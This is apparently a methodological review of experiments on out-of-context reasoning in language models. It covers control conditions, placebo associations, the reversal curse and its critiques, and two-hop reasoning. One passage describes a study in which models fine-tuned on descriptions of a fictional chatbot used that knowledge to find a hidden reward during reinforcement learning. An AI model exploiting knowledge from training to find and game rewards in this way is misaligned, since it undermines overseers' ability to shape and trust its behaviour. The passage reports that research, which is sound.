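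The correction is a difference-in-differences, which subtracts the rise on unrelated questions from the rise on the question of interest. Let T₀ and T₁ be the log-probability of the answer to the target question before and after training, and U₀ and U₁ its average log-probability after unrelated questions. The measure is

D = (T₁ − T₀) − (U₁ − U₀).

Suppose the training text mentions Daphne Barrington hundreds of times, and the results in nats are:

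| Log-probability of "Daphne Barrington" after | Before training | After training | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" | −9.0 | −4.0 | 5.0 |
| Questions about who directed other films | −9.5 | −5.0 | 4.5 |

Training made her name 148 times more likely on the target question, but almost all of that gain, measured in nats, came from the model becoming more likely to name her as a director in general. D is only 0.5 nats, so training made her name only about 1.65 times more likely than the general rise predicts.

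Raw probabilities would hide this. Her probability rises by 1.8 percentage points on the target question and 0.7 on the others, so nearly two-thirds of the rise seems to remain after the correction. This happens because a name that becomes 90 times more likely everywhere gains the most percentage points where it started highest. Logarithms avoid the problem as long as the general rise multiplies the probability by about the same factor for every question, which the experimenter can check by looking at each unrelated question separately. If the rises on those questions range from 3.5 to 5.5 nats, a rise of 5.0 on the target question is unremarkable.

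Logarithms can also make a tiny effect look large. In the reinforcement learning experiment with Pangolin, Berglund and colleagues also prompted the model as Narwhal, which was described in that experiment as speaking Spanish. The share of Narwhal's replies in Spanish rose from 0.01% to 0.15%, a rise of 2.7 nats, but they rightly call the effect very small.

It is safer for the unrelated questions to ask who directed films that are absent from the training text. If they asked about the weather, a director's name would be an unlikely answer however often training repeated it, so the experimenter would subtract too little and D would be too large. If they asked about films whose directors appear in the training set, the model may have learned the right answers, which would lower Barrington's probability and again make D too large.

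If every name appears equally often in the training data, comparing the correct name with wrong names from the same data makes much the same correction. This comparison isn't possible when the training data concerns only one name, as in Andrew Mayne's test of the reversal curse.

The correction also changes how impressive a 2025 result looks. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested abduction, which means inferring the most likely explanation of an observation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three invented chatbots, Pangolin, Albatross and Axolotl. Axolotl, for example, uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers then showed the models a conversation in which the assistant behaved like one of the three and asked for its name.

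After seeing one or more replies in German, GPT-4o fine-tuned on the chatbot descriptions called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. Control models without this fine-tuning never identified themselves as any of the chatbots, but they had never seen the names, so their result is little evidence about inference. The more useful comparison is with the fine-tuned model before it saw any examples, when it already called itself Pangolin 49% of the time. The German replies therefore raised the rate by at least 35 percentage points, and the odds from about 1 to 1 to at least 5 to 1. This is a clear effect, but much smaller than the gap between 84% and zero.

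GPT-4o did not reliably name Albatross, and it named Axolotl less often after seeing replies full of vowels than before. GPT-4o mini showed no sign of the inference for any chatbot. Imran and colleagues suggest that Albatross and Axolotl may be harder to produce because their names take more tokens. But they add that this wouldn't explain why GPT-4o was also better at describing Pangolin's behaviour than that of the others. Testing only GPT-4o on Pangolin would have suggested a much more general ability than these results support.

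### Removing only the relevant facts

A control model should have the same training as the main one, minus the facts in question. Berglund and colleagues came close to this when they tested whether training on descriptions of the chatbot Pangolin would help a model find a hidden reward. Their full training set had 300 descriptions for each of ten chatbots and 50 demonstrations for each of two. For the control models, they removed Pangolin's descriptions, just under 10% of the roughly 3,100 documents. Both training sets included descriptions and demonstrations of a chatbot that speaks French, so the control models also had examples of a chatbot replying in another language.

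The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B five times on each version, with different seeds. They then ran reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded replies more likely, ten times on each fine-tuned model. Film reviews earned up to 1 point for positive sentiment and another 10 for being in German.

The models fine-tuned on text about Pangolin reached an average reward of 9.16, while the controls levelled off at about 0.95. The Pangolin models replied in German 88% of the time, which accounts for 8.8 points of their average and leaves less than 0.4 for positive sentiment. The controls earned nearly all the points available for sentiment and almost none for German. Ten further runs started from LLaMA without any fine-tuning, and those models behaved like the controls.

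This shows convincingly that the 300 documents made the difference, but it doesn't fully show how. Removing Pangolin's descriptions also removed hundreds of mentions of German. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model tries, so a model that had become slightly more likely to reply in German, whichever chatbot it was playing, might also have found the reward. A stricter control would keep the 300 descriptions but swap Pangolin's task with that of another chatbot, such as Kakapo, so that the model still read about German as often as the main models did. A model trained this way would probably fail to find the reward too, given how quickly the main models found it, but that is a guess.

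Imran and colleagues made a similar comparison with a looser control. In their second experiment, they trained GPT-4o over seven rounds to talk like Axolotl. The share of words beginning with a vowel in the training replies rose from 30–40% in the first round to over 90% in the last. A model first trained on the chatbot descriptions reached 50% in its own replies after four rounds, while a model without this earlier training needed seven. GPT-4o mini again showed no significant difference.

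The two GPT-4o models differed in more than their information about Axolotl. Only one was trained on hundreds of short questions and answers about chatbots, and the researchers acknowledge that this made its replies shorter, with unknown effects. Shorter replies might well be easier to fill with words that begin with vowels. A control trained only on material about Pangolin and Albatross would have had the same kind of training.

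They also asked the main model its name after each round. If it had worked out that it was being trained to act as Axolotl, it should have given that name more often as its behaviour became more Axolotl-like. The share of answers giving that name rose at first but fell steadily after the second round, and by the sixth it was lower than before the rounds began. The model may have forgotten the descriptions as it learned new things, as the researchers suggest. It is also possible that the descriptions made the behaviour easier to learn without the model inferring anything about its identity.

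### A placebo for inference

A model can pass every comparison so far and still not be using the connection the experimenter has in mind. Suppose it learns that Russ lives in Paris and infers that he speaks French. It may have relied on facts about France, or on a pattern in the training text, where other people who live in Paris also speak French. A placebo distinguishes these explanations by giving the model an equally regular association between two things that have no real connection.

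Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, ran this comparison on five models with seven to nine billion parameters. They assigned each of 100 invented people to one of five cities. The training text included everyone's city but the language of only four people per city, and the models had to supply the language of the other 80. In the real version, people in Paris spoke French. In a re-paired version, people in Paris spoke Mandarin and people in Berlin spoke French. Three more versions linked unrelated things, such as country of birth and programming language, so that a person born in Brazil codes in Assembly.

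The researchers ranked ten candidates (the five cities and the five languages) by probability and recorded the position of the correct one, with 0 as the top. Random ordering gives an average of 4.5. A model that ranks the languages above the cities, but orders the languages randomly, averages 2.0.

| Model | City–language, real | City–language, re-paired | Country–programming language | Profession–colour | Sport–music |
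|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Every model did best on the real association, but 17 of the 20 spurious results were also better than 2.0. Gemma learned that Parisians speak Mandarin almost as well as it learned that they speak French. If the researchers had tested only the real version, Gemma's perfect score would have looked like good evidence that it was using world knowledge. The spurious version shows that it could have scored nearly as well without that knowledge.

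Some of these numbers are uncertain, such as Qwen's 4.55, which has a standard error of 2.33 over three seeds. The researchers also tried six learning rates for each model and association and reported the best test result, which makes all the scores look better than they should. Their re-paired version is also a harsh placebo, because the model's existing association between Paris and French competes with Mandarin. A model could fail there because of that interference, so the versions without any prior association are a useful addition.

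Huang and colleagues call the spurious inferences hallucinations. That seems a little harsh, because every example the models were given supported the pattern. If everyone you have met from one country uses the same programming language, you can reasonably guess that the next person does too. But the label doesn't affect what the result means for experimental design.

Their theory explains why the models draw both kinds of inference. They analyse a simplified one-layer model and measure its margin, the amount by which the score of the right answer exceeds that of any wrong one. The margin is at least 1 on the training examples. They prove that it is at least the smaller of 1 and √(m_train/m_test) for a person whose language the training text leaves out, where m_train is the number of people per city whose language the text gives and m_test is the number whose language it doesn't. In their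 experiment these numbers are 4 and 16, so the bound is 0.5. The formula depends only on how many examples there are, not on whether cities have anything to do with languages.

The proof requires the model to keep two of its weight matrices separate. When the researchers merged them into one, the model could still express exactly the same functions, but the margin among the candidate languages fell to zero and the model could only guess. Real models keep these matrices separate, but they also have many more layers, so the proof explains their behaviour at most partially.

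The effect also appeared with real names. The researchers took 500 people from a public question-answering dataset and randomly paired ten birthplaces with ten sports. Ranking the sports above everything else, but in random order, would give the correct sport an average rank of 4.5 among the 20 candidates. The five models averaged between 0.68 and 3.30, although Llama's 2.29 had a standard error of 4.26 and so is very weak evidence.

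An experimenter can also build a placebo into a series of conditions. Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 chatbots from two invented news sources that contradicted each other. For 40 of the chatbots, further training examples showed which source was right. They then tested whether GPT-3 would believe the more reliable source about the other 20. It sided with one source, TechNews, 98% of the time when TechNews had always been right, and 92% when TechNews had been right three times in four. When both sources had been right equally often, the training gave no reason to prefer either, but GPT-3 still sided with TechNews 60% of the time. The 92% should therefore be compared with 60% instead of an assumed 50%.

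### Two models that should differ

When a study predicts that training will change a model in a particular direction, a second model trained in the opposite direction is a good control. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to name teams from coastal US states as its favourites, and another to name teams from the American South. Each training set had about 100 examples. He predicted that the coastal model would become more liberal and the southern one more conservative. He chose nine political questions in advance, each asking for a rating from 0 to 9.

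Both fine-tuned models moved away from the original, sometimes a long way. The original rated its support for gay marriage at 9 with near certainty, while both fine-tuned models occasionally gave 1. But the two usually agreed with each other, and neither showed a clear partisan tilt. Both became more supportive of gun rights and of abortion. If Terry had trained only the southern model, its increased support for gun rights would have fitted his prediction. Because the coastal model changed in the same way, the region of the teams probably had little to do with it.

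It remains unclear what did change the answers. Terry suggests that the models had learned to express opinions at all, since the original model's usual reply is that it has none. He also suggests that something specific to sport may have contributed, or that fine-tuning had made the models less coherent, which would spread out their ratings. When he asked them to explain their more extreme answers, some replies were nonsense or contradicted the rating.

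Terry didn't train a control model on opinions unrelated to sport or politics, such as favourite colours, so he can't separate these explanations. If that model gave the same scattered ratings, sport would be irrelevant. He also trained only one model on each set, so he can't tell whether the small differences between the models are larger than those between two runs on the same data.

### The smallest set of runs

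To claim that a model answers by combining stored facts, an experimenter needs at least two fine-tuning runs, one on the original pairs and one on a re-pairing. Suppose Russ's spouse, Hay, was born in Showing in run A's training text and in Marble in run B's. Asked where Russ's spouse was born, the model answers "Showing" 30% of the time after run A and 4% of the time after run B. The 26-point difference can't come from the format, the sound of the names or how often the training text mentions Showing, because these are the same in both runs. Run A also serves as the control for run B's answer, "Marble". The experimenter still has to search the training text for leaked answers and the replies for written reasoning, because the effects of both would change with the pairing and this comparison can't rule them out.

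A positive claim doesn't strictly need a separate test of recall, since a model that answers correctly for the right reason must have learned the facts. But if the training set includes demonstrations of the inference and the claim is that the model understands the connection, the experiment needs a third run with a placebo association.

A claim that the model cannot combine the facts needs extra test questions more than extra training runs. The easiest test is to ask the same question with a chain of thought allowed. If the model then answers correctly nearly every time, it has learned both facts and can combine them in writing, so further recall tests add little. If it fails, the experimenter needs the recall questions and the facts-in-prompt test to find out why. In reversal experiments, a chain of thought may not help, because writing out its reasoning doesn't give the model a name it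 can't retrieve from the description. Those experiments need at least a test of recall in the trained order and the reversed question with the fact in the prompt.

A negative claim also needs evidence that the test could have detected a success. The experimenter can fine-tune a second copy of the model on documents that state the conclusion outright for some of the couples, in different words from the test question. If that model still scores zero on those couples, the question or the scoring is at fault. This has to be a separate run, because in the main run the added documents would also act as auxiliary demonstrations.

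## How well has the reversal curse held up?

The reversal curse is a claim about what models fail to do, and bad questions or bad scoring could produce the same failure. Berglund and colleagues published it in September 2023, using models that are now far out of date, and critics soon blamed the training format. The finding has held up against that objection, but its meaning has narrowed because a 2024 study found that models that can't produce the reversed answer can often pick it from a list.

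### Invented celebrities

The main experiment used 90 invented celebrities, each with a name and a description that fits only that person. Thirty appeared in training with the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'"), 30 with the description first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne"), and 30 in both orders, in separate documents. The last group was auxiliary data, included to show the models that facts can appear in either order. Each fact had 30 wordings for each order it appeared in, for a total of 3,600 short documents. Rewording never changed the order.

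The researchers then tested the people from the first two groups with ten new prompts in each direction. The largest GPT-3 gave these exact-match scores:

| Order in training | Question in the trained direction | Question in the reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 96.7% makes the zeros informative because it shows that questions of this form could elicit a name and that the scoring could recognise it. The model could name Uriah Hawthorne when asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies", but it never named Daphne Barrington when asked the same kind of question about her film. It had learned something about her, because it gave the exact description half of the time when prompted with a name from her group.

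The models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt. With three worked examples before the fact, the smallest GPT-3 model reversed all 30 name-first facts and 29 of the 30 description-first ones, and the larger models reversed all of them.

Guessing at random among the names of the name-first celebrities would have scored 3.3% on questions about them, so 0.0% is worse than chance. The model probably preferred names that had come after a description in training, as Lampinen and colleagues later found Gemini did. Those names all belonged to other people, so they were always wrong here. A score below chance can exaggerate the failure, but the log-probabilities of the correct names showed no sign of partial learning either.

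The instruction experiment showed the same pattern. The researchers held back 100 of its 1,100 question-answer pairs for testing. The Llama-1 models got over 80% of these right when the instruction gave the question first, but less than 7% when it gave the answer first.

### Real celebrities

The experiment on real people is the best known and the least conclusive. The researchers took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb, a film database, and asked GPT-4 for their parents. It named a parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs. They then asked GPT-4 for a child of each of those parents, and it named the right one for 33% of them. (A figure caption in the same paper gives 28%.)

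These percentages have different denominators. The 33% covers only the pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, which favours the first direction. But this selection can't explain the whole gap. Even if GPT-4 could have named the child in all of the roughly 430 pairs left out, it would have scored only 47% on all 2,000 possible pairs.

The researchers call their conclusions tentative because they don't know what text GPT-4 was trained on. If that text mostly contains "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and rarely the reverse, the gap is what the reversal curse predicts. But one question also contains a famous name and the other an obscure one, and a model may be better at using a well-known name as a cue, whatever order it learned the fact in. This problem doesn't arise with the invented celebrities because they are all equally unknown.

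Another weakness is that the list of parents came from GPT-4 itself, and the paper describes no independent check of it. Any parent GPT-4 made up would count as a success when it was asked for the parent and almost certainly as a failure when it was asked for the child. The prompt also told GPT-4 to reply "I don't know" when unsure and included an example of that reply, which may have discouraged guesses about obscure people. Tom Cruise's mother appears in print under more than one name, and a member of the team later agreed that she was a poor example to lead with. But the same gap appeared in Llama-1 base models, which had not been trained to withhold personal information, so GPT-4's caution about individuals isn't the whole explanation.

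### Did the training format cause the failure?

Andrew Mayne's blog post *Is the Reversal Curse Real?* (2023) made the most specific early objection, which concerned how the models were trained. OpenAI's fine-tuning service at the time accepted each example as a prompt and a completion. If an experimenter split a sentence after "Daphne Barrington is" and computed the loss only on the completion, the model would get no practice at producing her name, and its later failure to produce it would be unsurprising.

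If the loss covers the whole sentence, training raises

log P(name) + log P(description | name).

If the loss covers only the completion, training directly raises only P(description | name). A reversed question depends on P(name | description), which isn't in the loss whether or not the name is included. Including the name should therefore make "Barrington" more likely in general, but there is no direct reason for it to make "Barrington" more likely after a question about her film.

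According to readers' descriptions at the time, Mayne fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on whole sentences and then asked reversed questions about an invented fact. The model answered correctly when the fact was about Tom Cruise, but not when it was about Uriah Hawthorne. The reversal-curse team replied that their own training loss had covered the prompt as well as the completion. They added that training on one name may only make the model say "Tom Cruise" more often, whatever the question.

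Their second point is hard to answer without more data. Cruise is already a likely reply to almost any question about a film star, and Mayne's training repeated his name. The failure with Hawthorne also counts against the format as an explanation, because the format was the same in both cases. A fairer test would give random invented descriptions to 30 famous people, then compare the probability of each correct name with that of the other 29.

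On the first point, the paper's appendix supports the team. It reports that they did not mask the loss on prompts in the smallest GPT-3's hyperparameter sweep or on the larger dataset, and that they used the sweep's best settings for the bigger models. It doesn't mention masking for the Llama models. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes the original training as sequence-to-sequence, which suggests that only the completion counted toward the loss, and presents its own loss over the whole document as a change from that. For GPT-3, that description conflicts with the appendix.

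Lin's results make the dispute much less important. Lin's team trained six open-weight models on the same documents with the loss on every word, and the models still scored between 0.3% and 3.9% on open questions that reversed a name-first fact. One participant in the 2023 discussion worried that outsiders can't check exactly what OpenAI's service optimises, and that the company could start training the reverse direction without telling anyone. Using open-weight models also avoids this problem.

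### The same facts as multiple choice

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights on the name-first and description-first facts, leaving out the group that appeared in both orders. They then asked about each person in two ways, as an open question and as a choice among four options. The scores for Llama 3 8B, averaged over three seeds, were:

| Order in training | The question gives | Open question | Multiple choice |
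|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | The name | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| Name first | The description | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description first | The name | 4.9% | 28.1% |
| Description first | The description | 86.1% | 31.4% |

Guessing scores 25% on the multiple-choice questions. The open-question figures are the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply, not exact-match accuracy. A wrong description can therefore score a few points for words like "the" and "of", which may explain the entire 4.9%.

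The open questions reproduce the reversal curse, but the multiple-choice scores are surprising. After learning, name first, that Daphne Barrington directed a film, the model could usually pick her from a list of four names when asked about the film, although it almost never produced her name unaided. After learning facts description first, the model could name the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" when asked directly, but it did little better than guess when it had to pick him from four names.

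The other five models showed the same pattern. They scored 65% to 75% on multiple-choice questions about name-first facts and 22% to 29% on those about description-first facts. Two models with 70 billion parameters gave broadly similar results, though the team reused settings chosen for the small models. Training for 20 epochs instead of three left the description-first scores at chance.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to what they call a thinking bias, a tendency to recall facts about people by starting from their names. To look for it, they asked the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option. The subject of that fact was a name 70% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and question type. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because English sentences about people usually begin with the name. A model could recall Hawthorne from the description and still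 write "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer".

When asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies" without answer options, a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B correctly answered "Uriah Hawthorne". When asked to choose the composer from four names, the same model wrote that it was Xavier Pendleton and chose him. Seeing the names apparently led it to start from a name, and it had never learned to get from Hawthorne's name to his work.

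The team also estimated how much each part of the prompt affected the choice of option. They multiplied each attention weight by the sensitivity of the loss to that weight, then added up the results for names and for descriptions. In the middle and later layers of two Llama 2 models, names scored much higher than descriptions, whether the names were in the question or among the options. This fits the explanation, although this kind of measure shows where information comes from without showing how the model uses it.

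### Association or understanding?

Lin and colleagues conclude that models can understand that A and B are the same, and that the curse is more likely a problem with backward recall. The evidence for the recall problem is good, but the multiple-choice scores don't fully support the claim about understanding.

A simpler explanation, which could also account for Calderon's multiple-choice results, fits every row of the table. When the names are among the options, the model can recall forwards from each name to its description and notice which description matches the one in the question, so it never has to recall a name from the film. The tests with the fact in the prompt had already shown that models can do something like this matching.

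Each name appeared with its description equally often in both groups, but only the name-first facts helped with multiple choice. As Lin and colleagues note in a footnote, this rules out the simplest associative explanation, that the model picks whichever name it saw most often near the description. An association that runs from the name to the description would still predict their results.

An experimenter could separate these accounts by offering options that identify the answer without containing it. For example, the question could ask for the initials of the director of "A Journey Through Time" and offer D.B., X.P., A.C. and K.S., so that the model has no name from which to recall the film. If the model chose D.B. far more often than chance, it would have some backward recall, and if it did no better than chance, the 78.3% came from recalling the film from the names.

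In 2023, one reader tried a version of the multiple-choice test, asking GPT-3.5 which of several film actors was Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. He offered the exchange as evidence that the model had trouble retrieving the answer rather than inverting the logic. This is only an anecdote, based on one question and about ten minutes of adjusting the prompt, but it agrees with Lin's later result.

Lampinen's team got the opposite result from multiple choice, where Gemini almost never picked the right name. The wrong options may explain much of the difference. Lin's options came from the same group as the tested fact, so for a name-first fact, none of the four was the kind of name that Gemini preferred. The two teams also used different models, so this explanation is uncertain, but it suggests that a multiple-choice score on reversed facts can depend heavily on where the wrong answers come from.

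Worked examples didn't remove the problem. Lin's team added a second group of invented people, also presented with the description before the name, along with multiple-choice questions about them and the correct answers. The models improved on new questions about those people but stayed near chance on questions about the original group. In Berglund's earlier experiment, the models saw 30 celebrities in both orders and likewise didn't learn to reverse the rest.

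### Why a stored fact has a direction

A very small model shows how training can store a fact in one direction only. Suppose the model is a table W that gives a score W[x, y] to each possible next word y after the current word x, and turns the scores into probabilities with

P(y | x) = exp W[x, y] / Σ_z exp W[x, z].

Training on "A, then B" lowers the loss −log P(B | A) by raising W[A, B] and lowering the other scores in row A. The loss doesn't contain any score from row B, so W[B, A] doesn't change.

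Real models don't store a separate number for each pair of words, so an update to one pair can affect others. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) still derives the same asymmetry for simplified models, under certain assumptions about the loss and the parameters, and supports it with experiments on multi-layer transformers. If W were forced to be symmetric, so that W[A, B] always equaled W[B, A], the model would learn every reversal automatically, but it would also tend to learn "York New" from "New York".

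The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gave a similar explanation under *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, a LessWrong post copying the paper's introduction. He compared the stored fact to an entry in a look-up table. In his sketch, one part of the model responds to "Cruise" after "Tom" and makes "Mary", "Lee" and "Pfeiffer" likely in turn. Getting from Pfeiffer to Cruise would need a separate entry. *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?* (jbetker, 2023) also attributes the curse to how models look up knowledge, not how well they reason.

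Berglund and colleagues also partly moved away from describing the reversal curse as a failure of logic. The abstract in their LessWrong post said that models "exhibit a basic failure of logical deduction". A later version drops the phrase and adds that models can deduce the reverse when the fact is in the context, although the introduction still offers the older interpretation as one perspective. Some readers had objected that "the apple is red" doesn't imply "red is the apple". Statements with "is" can't always be reversed, but the objection doesn't apply to this dataset because each description picks out one person.

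Their remaining claim is that in ordinary text, a fact that appears in one order is more likely to appear in the other, so a good learner would raise the probability of both. They also concede that models learn to predict what people write, so a model might infer the reversed fact and still not produce it. This is hard to rule out completely, but it would be strange for a model to leave out Barrington's name when answering an open question and yet choose it from a list.

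The different camps now agree that models can reverse a fact given in the prompt but cannot recall the beginning of a training sentence when given its end.

Some evidence for the asymmetry doesn't depend on invented facts or fine-tuning. A 2023 study by Roger Grosse's group used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a given output. In models with up to 52 billion weights, text in which A came before B had far more effect on the model's tendency to follow A with B than text in the other order. Similarly, translation examples with the English first had much more influence on translating English into Mandarin than examples with the Mandarin first. The estimates involve approximations, and outsiders can't easily repeat the work because the models were private. Researchers who trained models from scratch on synthetic data found the same failure to reverse.

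People also find it harder to recall sequences backwards. Most can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards, and Berglund's team cite several psychological studies of the effect. But they know of no human failure as complete as the zero scores in their first table.

### Training in both directions

The reversal curse is much weaker in models whose training includes the reverse direction, according to follow-up papers from 2023 and 2024 that a commenter listed under the LessWrong post. Bidirectional models such as BERT learn by filling in blanks using the words on both sides, so they also practise predicting a name from the description that follows it. Ordinary models also suffered much less from the curse when researchers trained them on reversed text as well as normal text.

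This is useful for building models, but another commenter objected that it sidesteps the question. As with Lampinen's augmented data, a model that has read the fact in both orders only has to recall it.

### Newer models

Lampinen's 2025 study and Calderon's 2026 study also found the reversal curse in models newer than those of 2023. In Calderon's study, reversed questions about real facts were harder for the models only when the questions came without answer options, which is close to what Lin found with invented people.

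Neither study settles whether the best models of 2026 would reverse an invented fact after fine-tuning. Gemini 1.5 Flash dates from 2024, and Calderon's team could not control what their models had read. Reasoning before answering could also hide the curse, because a model can reach the right answer by recalling facts forwards in its chain of thought. Asked who directed "A Journey Through Time", it might write down several invented names, recall what each of them did, and pick the one that fits. With only 30 names this might work fairly often, so researchers testing backward recall have to forbid written reasoning, or at least read it.

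The most famous example, asking a model to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, is no longer a useful test. Zero to Mastery's *Exercise*, a lesson from an online coding school, tells students that newer models will probably answer correctly, and hints that they should think about when the study came out. Discussions of the study have since given the fact in both orders.

It is less clear how much the curse matters in practice. A member of the 2023 team argued in the LessWrong discussion that it is probably not a big deal, since many facts appear in both orders in training text and nobody had noticed the problem before. The paper adds that facts about obscure people may appear in only one order, and that models are most likely to miss these facts.

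Berglund and colleagues suggest a way to find facts that appear in only one order in a model's training text. Other researchers had already located every mention of particular people and things in the open training text of two older models, GPT-J and BLOOM. An experimenter could use those records to pick out the one-order facts and ask the models about them in both directions. This would repeat the celebrity experiment without its main weakness, because the experimenter would know what the training text contained.

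## How can recall of a stored answer be told apart from inference?

Balesni and colleagues introduce two-hop reasoning with the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" A model that immediately answers "Yoko Ono" may have inferred this from two facts, that John Lennon performed the song and that he was married to Ono. It may instead have memorised the answer, or it may link "Imagine" directly with Ono, who shares the songwriting credit.

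Inventing the facts avoids this problem. But models learn most of what they know in pretraining, and an experiment on invented facts doesn't show whether they combine that knowledge. Researchers have therefore developed several ways to test for inference with real facts.

### The compositionality gap

Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the usual starting point, the compositionality gap, in 2022 in tests of GPT-3. It is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong, out of those for which it answers both one-hop questions correctly. If a model knows both facts for 400 two-hop questions and gets 240 of them wrong, its gap is 60%.

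Newer models still have a gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured a gap of 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model and 39% for the largest, averaged over four tasks, with no improvement between 70 and 405 billion weights. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, which reasons before it answers. In a smaller test, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) evaluated three models with one to two billion weights on 20 chains of facts. Together the models answered 119 of the 120 one-hop questions correctly, but each answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions. They often gave the bridge entity as the answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country.

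The size of the gap doesn't identify its cause. Let r be the share of questions whose answer the model has stored or can reach by a direct link, and c the share of the remaining questions that it answers by combining facts. Its success rate is

S = r + (1 − r)c.

A gap of 60% means that S is 0.4. That fits a model that memorised 40% of the answers and can't combine facts (r = 0.4, c = 0), a model that memorised none and combines facts 40% of the time (r = 0, c = 0.4), and mixtures such as r = 0.25 and c = 0.2.

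The failures are ambiguous too. Khandelwal and Pavlick prompted their models with ten pairs of inputs and outputs, so a model had to work out that "Cape Fear" should give 1942 because its director, Martin Scorsese, was born that year. A model that misunderstood the task would fail even if it could combine the facts. In another task, which asked for the headquarters of the company that makes a product, a model could sometimes answer correctly without completing the second step. Toyota makes the Toyota Alphard and has its headquarters in the city of Toyota, so a model that stopped at the bridge entity, the company, would be marked correct.

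Comparing gaps between models is also risky. A larger model can recall more obscure facts, and combinations of those facts are less likely to appear explicitly in text. Its gap could therefore stay the same even if it were better at combining facts. A fair comparison uses only questions whose individual facts every model can recall.

### Filtering by co-occurrence

One way to reduce r is to remove questions whose answers a model could have linked directly to their subjects. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which is also her country, so a model could get it right without knowing anything about 1984.

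"Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?" uses a test set that began as about 100,000 questions generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The researchers discarded every question whose first and last items appeared together, under any of their names, in a collection of 4.8 billion documents from six public training corpora, which left 7,232 questions. They also dropped a question for a particular model if that model listed several candidate answers, wrote down the bridge entity (the intermediate item linking the first to the last), or answered correctly even with the subject removed.

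Among the questions whose single facts they knew, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 8.4% without a chain of thought and GPT-4o answered 7.6%. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o answered 92.8%. But the results depended heavily on the kind of bridge entity:

| Bridge entity | Questions in the dataset | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |

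In 96% of the dataset's questions, the intermediate answer is a year, so the overall score mostly measures performance on those questions. A different mix of questions could have led to a very different conclusion about these 2024 models.

Yang and colleagues speculate that models do well on countries because pretraining text often presents facts about a country together. Names may also help by hinting at the country. One question asks for the national anthem of the country where Manuel S. Enverga University Foundation is located. The filter checks for documents that contain both the university and the anthem, "Lupang Hinirang", but not for a looser association between Filipino names and Philippine things. Yang and colleagues removed the obvious cases, such as the University of Washington, but a model may pick up on subtler ones.

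Models scored about three times as high on a comparison set that had the same mix of question types but was not filtered. The researchers also checked the celebrity questions that Press's group had used and found that, for 85% of them, the subject and answer appeared together in a single public corpus.

Some of the threefold difference may have another cause, though. Two names can appear in the same long document without the model linking them, so the filter also removes questions that a model would have answered by inference. The remaining questions are probably about more obscure subjects, which may be harder to reason about even when the model knows each fact. The filter can also miss text outside the 4.8 billion documents, so the researchers searched the web through Google as a check, and the strong results for some question types persisted.

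Their best evidence comes from OLMo 7B, a model whose training text is completely public. They tested 557 saved versions from across its pretraining and confirmed that the subject and the answer never appeared in the same training sequence. For 110 questions, the model knew both facts at some point and didn't seem to be guessing. It answered 13 of these correctly at some point, and in 12 of the 13 it learned the single facts first. Thirteen is a small number, and a model tested 557 times has many chances to be right once. But we would expect this order if the model were inferring the answer, and memorisation can't explain these cases because no training sequence contained both the subject and the answer.

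### Shortening the question

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, wrote 82,020 two-hop questions and, like Balesni's group, dropped those that a model could still answer with part of the question missing. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the shortened versions were "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". This filter needs no access to training text, and it removed 10% to 14% of the questions, depending on the model.

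The first version catches answers the model gives just because they are popular, and the second catches a direct link between the song and Ono. Neither catches a model that memorised the whole question, since it may give the memorised answer only when it sees the full wording. The filter also checks only the model's most likely answer, so it misses a link that makes "Yoko Ono" the second most likely reply to the shortened question. That link may still be what makes the model answer "Yoko Ono" to the full question.

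The filter can also discard real inference. Given "The spouse of Imagine is", a model may treat "Imagine" as referring to the song's performer, recall Lennon, and then recall his wife. This combines two facts, but the filter counts it as a shortcut.

### Changing one stored fact

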